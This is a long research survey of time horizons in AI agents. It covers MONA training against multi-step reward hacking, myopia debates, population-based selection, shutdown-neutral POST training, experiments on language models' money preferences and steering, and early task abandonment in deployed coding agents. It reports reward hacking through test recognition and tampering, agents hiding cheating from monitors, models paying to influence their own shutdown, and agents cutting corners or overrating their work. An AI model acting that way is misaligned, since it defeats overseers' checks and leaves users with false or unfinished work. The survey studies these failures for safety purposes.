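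MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right outputs without solving the problem. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when developers could still detect and correct cheating. They intended it for more capable systems that might learn to hide their cheating from monitors.

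### How far approval can depend on outcomes

Approval would be more accurate if the overseer could look at what happened next. But that would also reward the agent for influencing what the overseer sees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself after this action | Allows only plans that the overseer could carry out |
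| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Allows only plans that the overseer can understand |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward and not mention that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task itself in a simulation | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a reward hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
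| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | This is ordinary training |

In the loan environment, one outcome-based method passed each summary to a fixed copy of a model, let that copy make the decision, and used the copy's reward as approval for the summary. The agent optimised only one step, yet it learned to slant its summaries so that the copy's decisions depended on nationality. The one-step horizon did not prevent this because the immediate reward already included the later outcome.

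This conflicts with the remedy for premature feedback in *RLHS*, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they score a chatbot's advice. The simulation helps raters who can't foresee that advice will turn out badly, but if the system can influence the simulated outcome, it is rewarded for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues prefer that overseers use their own foresight and rely on other methods to catch single-step problems.

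Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to explore settings between perfect approval and ordinary training. He reran the tabular version of the experiment and checked the neural-network results against data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. He then replaced the perfect approval with two small statistical models trained on recorded behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of tampering. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

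| Training method | Tampered | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never tampered, but it rarely did anything useful. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have taught the agent to do the task or to tamper.

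Heath also did not test the methods that depend most on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that safety declines steadily as approval depends more on outcomes, so the evidence for this is still mainly their one loan experiment. It shows that the protection can fail, but not how much dependence on outcomes it takes before it starts to fail.

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Even perfect results in these environments would not show what the agents had learned. Training is myopic when later outcomes don't reinforce the current step. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that such training need not produce myopic cognition, in which the trained system is indifferent to later outcomes.

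He considers an agent trained with γ = 0 on an approval function M(s,a), a score for taking action a in state s. Suppose the designers know the right reward and supply the best possible approval, Q*, the expected return from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. To predict which action will score highest, the agent has to work out where each one leads, just as an ordinary agent trained on the reward itself does. So both kinds of training favour systems that think about long-term consequences.

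Ngo also shows that any approval function can be turned into a reward function for a far-sighted agent with the same best policy:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next state s′)

For the server agent, starting the repair has an approval of 9.51 at γ = 0.99. Continuing it at the next step has an approval of 9.606, because the payoff is one step nearer. The equivalent reward for starting is therefore 9.51 − 0.99 × 9.606 = 0. The quick fix ends the task, so its equivalent reward is 6 − 0 = 6. Both match the original rewards. If approval and reward are interchangeable in this way, Ngo sees little reason to expect either to be safer than the other.

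He also thinks approval is harder to supply than a reward based on outcomes. A programmer can easily write a rule that recognises a won game of Go, but approving AlphaGo's moves one at a time would require understanding why each is good. Ordinary training can wait for the reply to an agent's email before rewarding the agent, but myopic training has to judge the email when the agent sends it. To judge every step well, an overseer may need to be considerably more capable than the agent.

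Ngo also does not think that approval prevents manipulation. He imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer tries to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough to show whether the book will sell, it may also be detailed enough for the propaganda to work on the overseer, who then approves the opening. A vaguer prediction would avoid this but make the overseer a poor judge of novels.

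Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that myopic training probably doesn't produce myopic cognition. He still defended such training, arguing that small errors in approval are much less likely than small errors in reward to make a catastrophe worthwhile for the agent. A simple reward, such as one point per berry collected, favours gaining power as a way to collect more berries. An overseer who judges each action can disapprove as soon as the agent starts seeking power. Shah also cited a boat-racing game in which an agent circled to collect points and never finished the race. A person judging each manoeuvre would not have approved of the circling.

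Ngo replied that an overseer who notices such behaviour could just as well penalise it through the reward. Shah thought that people are better at giving approval than at designing rewards. Both agreed that much depends on whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. If they can, for instance by recognising that a step breaks a rule, approval contains information that a reward for outcomes leaves out. Otherwise, the overseer is mentally calculating a reward and converting it into approval.

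It also matters whether approval errors are independent. Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps and the overseer wrongly approves each one 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five steps get through once in 100,000 attempts. But if one mistaken belief about the plan leads the overseer to approve all five, the plan gets through 10% of the time. Shah's argument is strongest when errors are independent, which they aren't in Ngo's novel.

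The MONA experiments give Shah some support. In the programming environment, the same imperfect scores led to better code when each counted only for its own step. The experiments also weaken one of Ngo's assumptions. His proof that approval and reward are equivalent requires that the agent can't influence its own evaluation, and he thought tampering with the training process would be too hard for an agent to stumble on. But the model in this environment could influence its evaluation without access to the training code, because writing the tests was part of its task.

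The MONA experiments don't show that the method produces myopic cognition. They measured behaviour on the kinds of task used in training, where an agent could have learned to take the approved actions whether or not it cared about later steps. A test for myopic cognition would have to give the trained agent a new chance to sacrifice immediate approval for a later gain. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that the model won't attempt it.

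### Selection between learners

An agent with γ = 0 can also acquire far-sighted behaviour from the process that selects it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward now and raises it at the next step. If it lowers the reward by 1 and raises the next by 3, an agent that always cooperates gains 2 per step, but one that counts only the immediate reward should never cooperate.

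Simple learning algorithms with γ = 0 defected, as expected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that trains many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly alters the learners' settings. Many learners began to cooperate, even though the reward and the discount factor stayed the same.

Cooperation emerges because the outer selection process compares learners by their results at the end of an interval, when their earlier actions have already taken effect. A learner that has been cooperating is still benefiting from its previous step at that point, so it scores better than one that has been defecting, and the process copies it. This can happen even if no individual learner values the future. The horizon of the resulting behaviour therefore depends partly on the selection process, which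 an engineer who checked only the discount factor γ would miss. Q-learning also sometimes led to cooperation without any outer selection.

Krueger and colleagues found the same effect in a prediction task. The best guess for each of two random numbers was 0, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict later. They also simulated a content recommender meant only to predict clicks. With population-based training, users' interests changed earlier, faster and further. The simulation assumed that recommendations influence users, so it shows that selection can strengthen this effect but doesn't measure how large the effect is in reality.

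The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits the next learner in that copy and gains nothing itself. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma and the prediction task, provided there were more copies than steps in the selection interval, but it didn't work well in the recommender simulation.

Companies select between models too. If a developer trains several assistants with γ = 0 and releases the one whose users are most active after a month, that choice favours any assistant that happens to get people into the habit of using it. Choosing once among a few models is much weaker selection than repeatedly copying the best of a population, so the effect would probably be smaller than in these experiments.

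### How an agent with γ = 0 might still cooperate with its future self

*Open Problems in Myopia*, co-written by Evan Hubinger, describes further difficulties for an agent that really does have a discount factor of 0. In its example, pressing a button gives the agent a reward of 1 now and takes 10 from whichever agent acts in the next episode. A myopic agent should press the button, and the designers want it to do so reliably because refraining resembles deception during training, in which a system gives up something now to be better placed later.

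The agent might refrain because it reasons about agents like itself. If its predecessor thinks the same way, the two probably make the same decision. Pressing then implies a total reward of 1 − 10 = −9 for the current episode, and refraining implies 0. The agent refrains for the sake of its own immediate reward, although its action can't change what its predecessor did.

Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 from every agent that acts after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that step 1,000 has passed, it expects to lose more than the 1 it gains, so it doesn't press. A system that can't tell whether it is still in training is in a similar position.

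In another example, the agent can either gain 1 or lose 1 so that the agent in the previous episode gains 10. It might choose the loss because it suspects that the earlier agent is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. A myopic agent can also have the wrong goal. If its goal at each moment is to leave the button alone, it will never press it, even if it doesn't care about the future. Hubinger and his co-author think training is unlikely to produce a myopic agent whose goal is simply to do well in training.

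One suggestion is to train agents to decide in a way that ignores these connections. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, would make the agent press the button in the first example, since pressing can't affect the past. But an agent that follows this theory may do better on some problems by changing how it makes decisions, so it might not keep the theory. Another is to limit what the overseer learns about an action. This makes the overseer harder to manipulate, but it also makes the approval less accurate.

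These are thought experiments about agents that reason carefully about their own copies and history. Krueger and colleagues' learners cooperated with their future selves without this reasoning, so their result is better evidence of a problem for current training methods. The thought experiments become more relevant as systems get better at recognising their own situation.

### Training agents not to care how long they run

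An alternative is to leave the agent's horizon long and try to remove only its interest in staying switched on. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues for agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run until shutdown. The agent prefers a good ten-step trajectory to a bad ten-step one, but has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any fifty-step one.

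Suppose an agent has an even chance of a short run, in which it earns a reward of 4, or a long run, in which it earns 20. It can give up 1 unit of reward to raise the chance of the long run to 90%. An agent that maximizes expected reward would do this, because its expected reward rises from 12 to 17.4. An agent that satisfies POST compares only outcomes of the same length. Giving up the unit leaves it with 3 instead of 4 if the run is short and 19 instead of 20 if it is long, so it has no reason to do so. A short horizon wouldn't guarantee that the agent declines, since staying on can also bring rewards within the next few steps.

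Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. He argues that such an agent would be useful and would let people shut it down. But ignoring these probabilities could lead it to choose badly. Suppose a faulty server has a 99% chance of running long enough to benefit from the lasting repair. Without discounting, the repair is worth 9.9 on average and the quick fix 6. An agent that gives the short and long runs equal weight values the repair at only 5, so it chooses the quick fix. This would be a new kind of horizon error, caused by giving the possible lengths the wrong weights.

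Thornley and his collaborators train such agents with a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent does a task several times and earns less for choosing a trajectory length it has already chosen. The discount applies to repetition, not to delay. Suppose the best performance at either of two lengths earns 1, and each earlier choice of the same length multiplies the reward by 0.9. Over four runs, always choosing the long trajectory earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while choosing each length twice earns 3.8. An agent that can't remember its earlier runs does best by choosing a length at random and then doing the task as well as possible in the time it has.

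*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) first tested the method on simple agents that collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to delay shutdown. The agents learned to choose randomly whether to delay shutdown, and to collect coins effectively either way. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) extended this to neural-network agents in grid worlds and to two eight-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. It tested both kinds of agent on tasks not used in training.

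They also gave the language models an unfamiliar kind of choice, in which a model could pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred:

| Measure | Qwen3, before → after training | Llama 3.1, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% → 30% | 42% → 23% |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

These results depend heavily on how a developer runs the model. If the model always takes its most likely option, the training almost eliminates attempts to influence shutdown. But language models often choose at random according to their probabilities, and a model with a 30% chance of paying to influence shutdown at each opportunity would do so at least once in ten opportunities 97% of the time. In theory, an agent with the intended preferences never pays, so the training moved the models towards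 that standard without reaching it. Another version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to four other open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters.

The test told the models what they could choose and what they would give up, which is much simpler than discovering a way to avoid shutdown during real work. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), neutrality about run length removes one source of resistance to shutdown, the preference for a longer run. An agent might still resist for another reason, such as a task that requires keeping a server online. POST also does not limit what the agent does while it is running, so the agent could gather resources or cause delayed damage within a run of any length. MONA, by contrast, restricts the agent to steps that an overseer approves.

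## Choice experiments that measure language models' time preferences

A trained language model has no discount factor that researchers can look up, so they infer its revealed horizon from its choices. The easiest choices to collect are answers to questions about money. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 collected such answers, and their results conflict. One small model seems more patient than people on one test and less patient on another.

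### From forced choices to a discount curve

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered language models $1,000 now or another sum later. The delay ranged from 1 to 60 months, and the later sum from half to 30 times as much. Each model had to name one of the two options. The researchers then built a discount curve in three steps:

1. For each delay, they recorded how often the model chose to wait for each later sum.
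2. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these frequencies and found the sum for which the model would wait half the time, its indifference point.
3. They divided $1,000 by the indifference point to get the weight of a dollar at that delay, then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic formula to the weights.

Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,500 in 12 months. It therefore gives money at that delay a weight of 0.67. A hyperbola with k = 0.042 per month and an exponential with γ = 0.967 per month both fit this weight. But at 60 months the hyperbola predicts a weight of 0.29 and the exponential 0.13, so researchers need indifference points at several delays to distinguish the two.

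A hyperbolic discount curve fit GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fit them poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger, and the exponential fit got worse. Because a hyperbola flattens out at long delays, Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value.

That conclusion is right only in a relative sense. A hyperbola gives more weight to long delays than an exponential that matches it at short ones, but it can still be very steep. With k = 1 per month, money 60 months away has a weight of 1.6%, compared with 55% under an exponential with γ = 0.99 per month. This hyperbola overtakes the exponential only after about 54 years, far beyond the delays in the experiment. The weight a model gives to the distant future depends on its k, and a hyperbola can fit well at any k.

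The researchers also left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so the trend with size applies only to models that behaved as if they discounted.

### Two estimates of patience for the same model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models the 27-question Kirby questionnaire and calculated the hyperbolic discount rate, k, that best matched each model's answers. A reward discounted at this rate loses half its value after a delay of 1/k.

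| Respondent | k per day | Delay that halves value (days) | Sum in a year worth $100 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 | $191 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 | $158 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 625 | $158 |
| People (control group from 1999) | 0.013 | 77 | $575 |

Every model had a k below 0.005, so rewards took more than 200 days to lose half their value. By this measure, the models were several times more patient than people. They were still impatient by financial standards, since even a k of 0.0016 means demanding a 58% annual return to wait. The questionnaire could have measured much greater patience, because its lowest rate corresponds to about 6% a year.

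Rios-Sialer and colleagues then ran a finer test on the two Qwen models. They kept each question's immediate sum and delay and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B switched in 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018, while Qwen3-8B switched in only 8, with a median k of 0.057. At these rates, a reward loses half its value in 56 days for Qwen3-4B and 18 days for Qwen3-8B, which is steeper discounting than in people.

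A likely reason for the conflict is that no single k describes these models. If a model demanded 50% more money for waiting, however long the wait, a question with a 7-day delay would give a k of 0.071 and one with a 160-day delay would give a k of 0.003. The actual estimates for Qwen3-4B also varied widely, with a mean of 0.076 and a maximum of 0.66.

The questions without a switch point are hard to interpret because some reflect extreme impatience and others reflect the opposite. Rios-Sialer and colleagues count them as extreme impatience, and some clearly were. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today. But in one condition Qwen3-8B chose to wait in 22 of the 27 original questions, and 14 questions had no switch point, so at least nine of those 14 must have started with a choice to wait. In one case the model chose to wait 117 days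 for the same $54 it could have had at once.

### Models that want less for waiting longer

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a more basic problem in open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. They offered the models choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week, with delays of up to 180 days. For each choice they calculated the premium r, the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one.

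If the sooner sum is available today, a hyperbolic agent is indifferent when

later sum / (1 + kd) = sooner sum, which means r = kd

where d is the delay. The premium the agent requires therefore rises in a straight line as the delay grows, and the slope of the line is k. Tak and colleagues estimated this line by fitting the probability of waiting to the delay and the premium.

For Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, the line sloped downwards, meaning the model needed less compensation for a longer wait. Most of the other models also lacked the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but it discounted only weakly over short delays, and switching its reasoning on or off moved its line.

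With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B nearly always took the option with the higher expected value when choosing between a certain sum and a gamble, so its failure wasn't a general inability to compare sums of money. It may have done better on these gambles because they have a textbook answer, whereas a question about delay has one only if an interest rate is given.

Together, the two studies give very different pictures of Qwen3-4B:

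| Test of Qwen3-4B | Result |
|---|---|
| 27 standard questions | k = 0.0025, more patient than people |
| Search for switch points | Median k = 0.018, less patient than people |
| The same search, with written reasoning | Median k = 0.037, with a switch point in only 10 of 27 questions |
| Fitted line, with reasoning | Longer delays need a smaller premium, so no meaningful k |

These results do not contradict the hyperbolic curves from *Utility Engineering*, because Tak and colleagues tested no frontier models on these questions and did not exclude inconsistent models. But the results suggest that a curve fitted to a small model's answers can be an artefact of the questions.

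### Investments that pay out after the deadline

Designers can also state the intended horizon in the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models' choices follow it, giving 30 models 960 investment prompts each. Every prompt offered $20,000 in 6 months or a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in 10 years. Most also told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit for a stated horizon, which ranged from 1 month to 50 years.

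The informative prompts are the 288 with horizons of 1, 2 or 5 years. Only the $20,000 arrives in time, so a model that respects the deadline should always choose it. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option instead.

| Stated horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
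| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without separate reasoning, was the main subject of the study. In about half of cases, it chose an investment that couldn't pay out in time, because at these three horizons it almost always picked whichever option was presented first. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same option in no more than 6% of cases.

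The original Qwen3-4B did worse, although its answers changed more smoothly with the horizon. The prompts don't rule out that a claim to $500,000 in ten years could be resold after two years, which might justify its choices. But resale value wouldn't justify a model's answer that depends on the order of the options.

Only some frontier models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of these cases: the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models merely follow a rule of choosing the early payment for any horizon under ten years. The experiment can't settle this, because the payment dates never changed and that rule always gives the right answer. Offering the larger sum after four years instead of ten would test this, since a model that compares the payment dates with the horizon would then choose the larger sum for a five-year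 horizon.

The order of the options also distorts estimates of patience. With no stated horizon, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option every time it came second but only 23% of the time when it came first. Taken alone, its overall rate of 62% would suggest a mild preference for waiting. Mazeika and colleagues also presented options in both orders and combined the answers. This cancels position bias on average, but it can make a model that responds mainly to position look nearly indifferent.

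Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are the newest models in the four studies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. The failures occurred mostly in small open models, so those results are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would respond to a deadline.

### Instructions to be patient or impatient

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a general instruction to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and measured how much this changed their answers. Each model saw eight choices between sums of about 20 cents, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and reported the first one where it would choose to wait.

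The discount factor calculated from the switch point could range only from 0.62 to 0.95, so an instruction could change it by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to this maximum. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, while the smaller Llama model's answers varied widely even when the question stayed the same.

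This method covers only a narrow range of discount factors. Even a factor of 0.95 over four weeks halves the value of money in about a year, so the list can't distinguish a moderately patient model from a very patient one. The method also hides inconsistency, because a model that reports a single switch point can't give inconsistent answers further down the list. People discount small sums more steeply than large ones, so results for 20 cents may not apply to larger decisions even if the models imitate people well.

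The two responsive models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when placed in a disaster. They chose patiently when told to act as an AI, which Mazyaki and colleagues interpret as models seeing themselves as future-oriented. The finance minister result suggests a simpler explanation, that the models give the answers the named character would be likely to give.

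If a model responds to such instructions, a designer can correct its horizon without retraining it. But a user or a document the model reads could change the horizon in the same way, so a time preference measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

### Locating and steering the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for the source of these choices. The model processes text through 36 layers, each of which produces numbers called activations.

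One experiment used pairs of options that never mention time, such as "firefighting and troubleshooting" and "culture-building and capability development". A simple classifier learned to tell from the model's activations whether an option was short-term or long-term. At layer 26, it was right for 99.2% of options it hadn't seen in training, and its accuracy stayed above 95% on options that did mention time. The activations came from the end of each option's text, so the result shows that the model represents whether an option is long-term, but not that it prefers short-term or long-term options.

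Another technique, activation patching, tests for a causal effect. In one example, the researchers used two prompts that were identical except that one included a sentence setting an 8-month horizon. The model chose $20,000 in 6 months with the sentence and $500,000 in 10 years without it. The researchers then copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, to see where this reversed the choice. Across 71 pairs of prompts, the largest effect came from layer 24, in the component that moves information between parts of the text.

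This is fairly good evidence that a stated horizon affects the choice through these layers, but weaker evidence that the model has a distinct mechanism for time preference. The methods agree only on layers 17 to 35, which make up more than half of the network. Many of those layers also contain unrelated information about whether an earlier step in a mathematics problem was wrong. Results from other Qwen3 models suggest that the mechanism is more spread out in larger models.

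The researchers then tried to change the preference directly by steering the model. They subtracted the average activations for short-term options from those for long-term options, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it processed new text. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the classifier worked best.

In 20 forced-choice prompts, the strongest setting multiplied the relative odds of the long-term text by about 3.4. This figure uses the average probability of each word or part of a word in the two options, so it doesn't mean the model would choose the long-term option 3.4 times as often. In 13 open-ended prompts, steering changed the model's advice. When asked how a team should handle a major challenge, the model emphasised resilience and shared purpose when steered one way, and deadlines and immediate communication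 when steered the other.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored these answers from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). The largest average shifts were +2.7 and −5.7. The researchers instructed it to look for words related to time, among other things, and did not check its scores against human ratings, so a change in vocabulary could account for part of the shift. Stronger steering made the output incoherent.

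Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not repeat the money questionnaire or the deadline prompts with steering, but doing so would be a much better test of whether steering lengthens the model's horizon. If it does, the premium needed for the model to choose a later payment should fall most for the longest delays. There would be no reason to expect that pattern if steering only made the model favour strategic language.

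### What answers about money can show

Much of this behaviour may be imitation of human writing. The questionnaire first told the Qwen models that they were a 35-year-old with a stable job. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues described a heroin user in treatment instead, k rose by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, close to the twofold difference between real heroin users and the control group. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering as the heroin user, it usually chose to wait because waiting would support recovery. Real patients were more impatient than other people, so the model seems to have reproduced what people write about recovery instead of how patients choose.

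Imitation could also explain why a hyperbola fits larger models' choices better. People discount the future roughly hyperbolically, and larger models reproduce human text more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data makes large models' preferences converge.

If a model learned impatience from human text and acted on it, its horizon would still be just as wrong as if the impatience came from a low γ. But there are several reasons to doubt that the preferences models show in choice experiments also guide their actions.

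The estimates don't even carry over from one question about money to another. Qwen3-4B's questionnaire answers gave a k of 0.0025. A hyperbolic agent with that k would value $100,000 in ten years at about $9,900 and $20,000 in six months at about $13,700, so it should take the $20,000. But Qwen3-4B chose the $100,000 in 97% of prompts that stated no horizon. The size of the sums may explain the difference, in which case a k estimated from small sums doesn't predict decisions about large ones.

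A model's written reasoning can also contradict its answer. In one case, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today, then chose to wait 19 days for $280. Mazeika and colleagues compared forced choices with free answers to questions such as which painting to save from a fire. In their free answers, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest in the forced choices just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many options, but a model could still often state one preference and act on another.

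Long tasks differ even more from these questions. A model has no use for the money, so its answer may be advice, a prediction of what people would choose, or part of a role it is playing. An agent repairing a server faces delays measured in steps of its own work, relies on habits from training on similar tasks, and isn't told the size and date of each reward. A model that recommends saving for retirement could therefore still choose a quick fix over a lasting repair.

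The money questions are most useful when the model's answer is the behaviour that matters, as it is for an assistant that gives financial advice. Such an assistant has a serious fault if it recommends whichever investment the user mentions first, whatever the cause. For agents, researchers could give several models both the money questions and a set of jobs that offer a quick fix or a lasting repair, after checking that each model can carry out the repair. If the models that wait for money also tend to choose the repair, the questionnaire would be an easy way to spot models likely to favour quick fixes. Money choices predict people's real decisions poorly, so the human results give little reason to expect a strong link.

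## Observations of deployed agents and recommendation systems

Some developers have seen deployed agents act as if they were planning over a short horizon. In 2025, Cognition found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes rushed or abandoned coding jobs while it still had plenty of room in its context window, a behaviour developers call "context anxiety". The remedies that worked suggest that the model misjudged how much room it had left, rather than giving later results too little weight.

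### Early finishing in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's instructions, tool results and output gradually fill this window. When it is full, the agent can't continue unless the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, clears some space.

Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported that Sonnet 4.5 improved the planning performance of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, by 18% and its end-to-end test scores by 12%. But the model managed its work so differently from earlier ones that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design. According to Fortune (2025), Cognition's researchers saw the model summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it neared its token limit. Its estimates of how many tokens remained were very precise but consistently too low, and when it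 wrongly estimated that it was running out, it cut corners or left tasks unfinished.

Cognition stopped the shortcuts by enabling a mode with a million-token window but capping the model's use at 200,000 tokens, the size of its ordinary window. The model had no more usable space than before, so the fix must have worked by changing how much space appeared to be left.

An engineering post from Anthropic compares two other remedies. In compaction, the harness replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary, and the same agent continues. In a context reset, the harness clears the context window and starts a new agent, which reads a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. Compaction wasn't enough to make Sonnet 4.5 work well on long tasks, so Anthropic's engineers relied on resets, although these made each run slower and more expensive.

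The resets soon became unnecessary, which shows that a correction for one model's apparent horizon can add overhead without any benefit for its successor. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone when engineers ran the same harness with the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. The earlier post describes the behaviour as largely removed, and reports dropping the resets and running Opus 4.5 in one continuous session with compaction.

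### Separating a short horizon from a wrong estimate

Suppose the server agent doesn't discount, and can choose between the quick fix, worth 6, and the lasting repair, worth 10. If it runs out of room halfway through the repair, it earns nothing. The repair is the better choice when the chance of having enough room is above 60%. If the real chance is 95% but the agent puts it at 40%, it values the repair at 4 instead of 9.5 and applies the quick fix, even though its reward and its weighting of the future are both correct.

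Making the context window appear larger would correct this agent but not one with a low discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the repair is worth 5.90 even if the agent is certain to have enough room, so it would still choose the quick fix. Cognition's remedy is therefore evidence against the idea that Sonnet 4.5 simply discounted later results too heavily.

The model may also have learned a habit. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, suggested that Anthropic had in effect trained the working methods of Claude Code, its coding tool, into the model. Claude Code compacts a session as the context window fills. If training episodes ended when the window was full, a model that wrapped up in time would have received more reward than one that ran out of space with the job half done. That habit would be a mistake in a harness that can extend the session. On this account, context anxiety does involve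 a horizon error, because the specified horizon was a single window and the intended one was the whole job. However, Kellogg inferred this from the model's behaviour and had no evidence from its training.

Compaction fits the habit explanation fairly well. It frees space, so a model with an accurate estimate should have relaxed afterwards. But a model that can't tell how much space compaction has freed would continue to underestimate it. Developers could separate the explanations by varying the length of the session and the amount of room they tell the model it has:

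| Session so far | Room left, as stated to the model | Wrong estimate | Habit triggered by long sessions | Low weight on the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Plenty | Continues | Wraps up | Wraps up |
| Short | Very little | Wraps up | Continues | Wraps up |
| Short | Plenty | Continues | Continues | Wraps up |

These predictions assume that the model accepts the stated figure, can do the rest of the job, and recognises when the job is done. The last two assumptions don't always hold. An agent that wrongly judges its work complete will stop early whatever its horizon, and Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own mediocre work. In one test, Opus 4.5, working alone, built a program for making video games in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. A harness with a separate planner and evaluator produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost.

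Test scores don't distinguish between these causes either. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports results on BrowseComp, a test of web research, for models that could compact their sessions. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Sonnet 4.5's score could have stayed flat because it stopped before it needed a larger budget. Anthropic instead says the later models were better at choosing what to remember.

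The improvement in Opus 4.5 doesn't reveal the cause either. Anthropic changed many things between the two models and didn't report in its posts how often either one finished early. To learn which change mattered, the company would have to train two versions of one model that differed in only one respect, such as whether episodes continued after the context window filled up.

### Code that becomes harder to extend

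A coding agent can also finish its job properly but leave extra work, which programmers call technical debt, for whoever changes the code next. Suppose a quick change takes one hour and adds 15 minutes to every later change, while a clean one takes three hours and adds nothing. The clean change saves time only if more than eight others follow it. For a script that someone will use once, the quick change is the right choice. An agent whose training episodes end when the first change passes its tests would always favour the quick change.

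*SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend their own code through a series of checkpoints. In one project, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of independent paths through the code, rose at every checkpoint, from 13 to 92. By the end, the function had two nearly identical blocks of code for each of seven command-line options, one for each way of typing the option. Opus 4.7 never wrote a shared routine to replace them, so changing how the options worked would require edits in up to 14 places.

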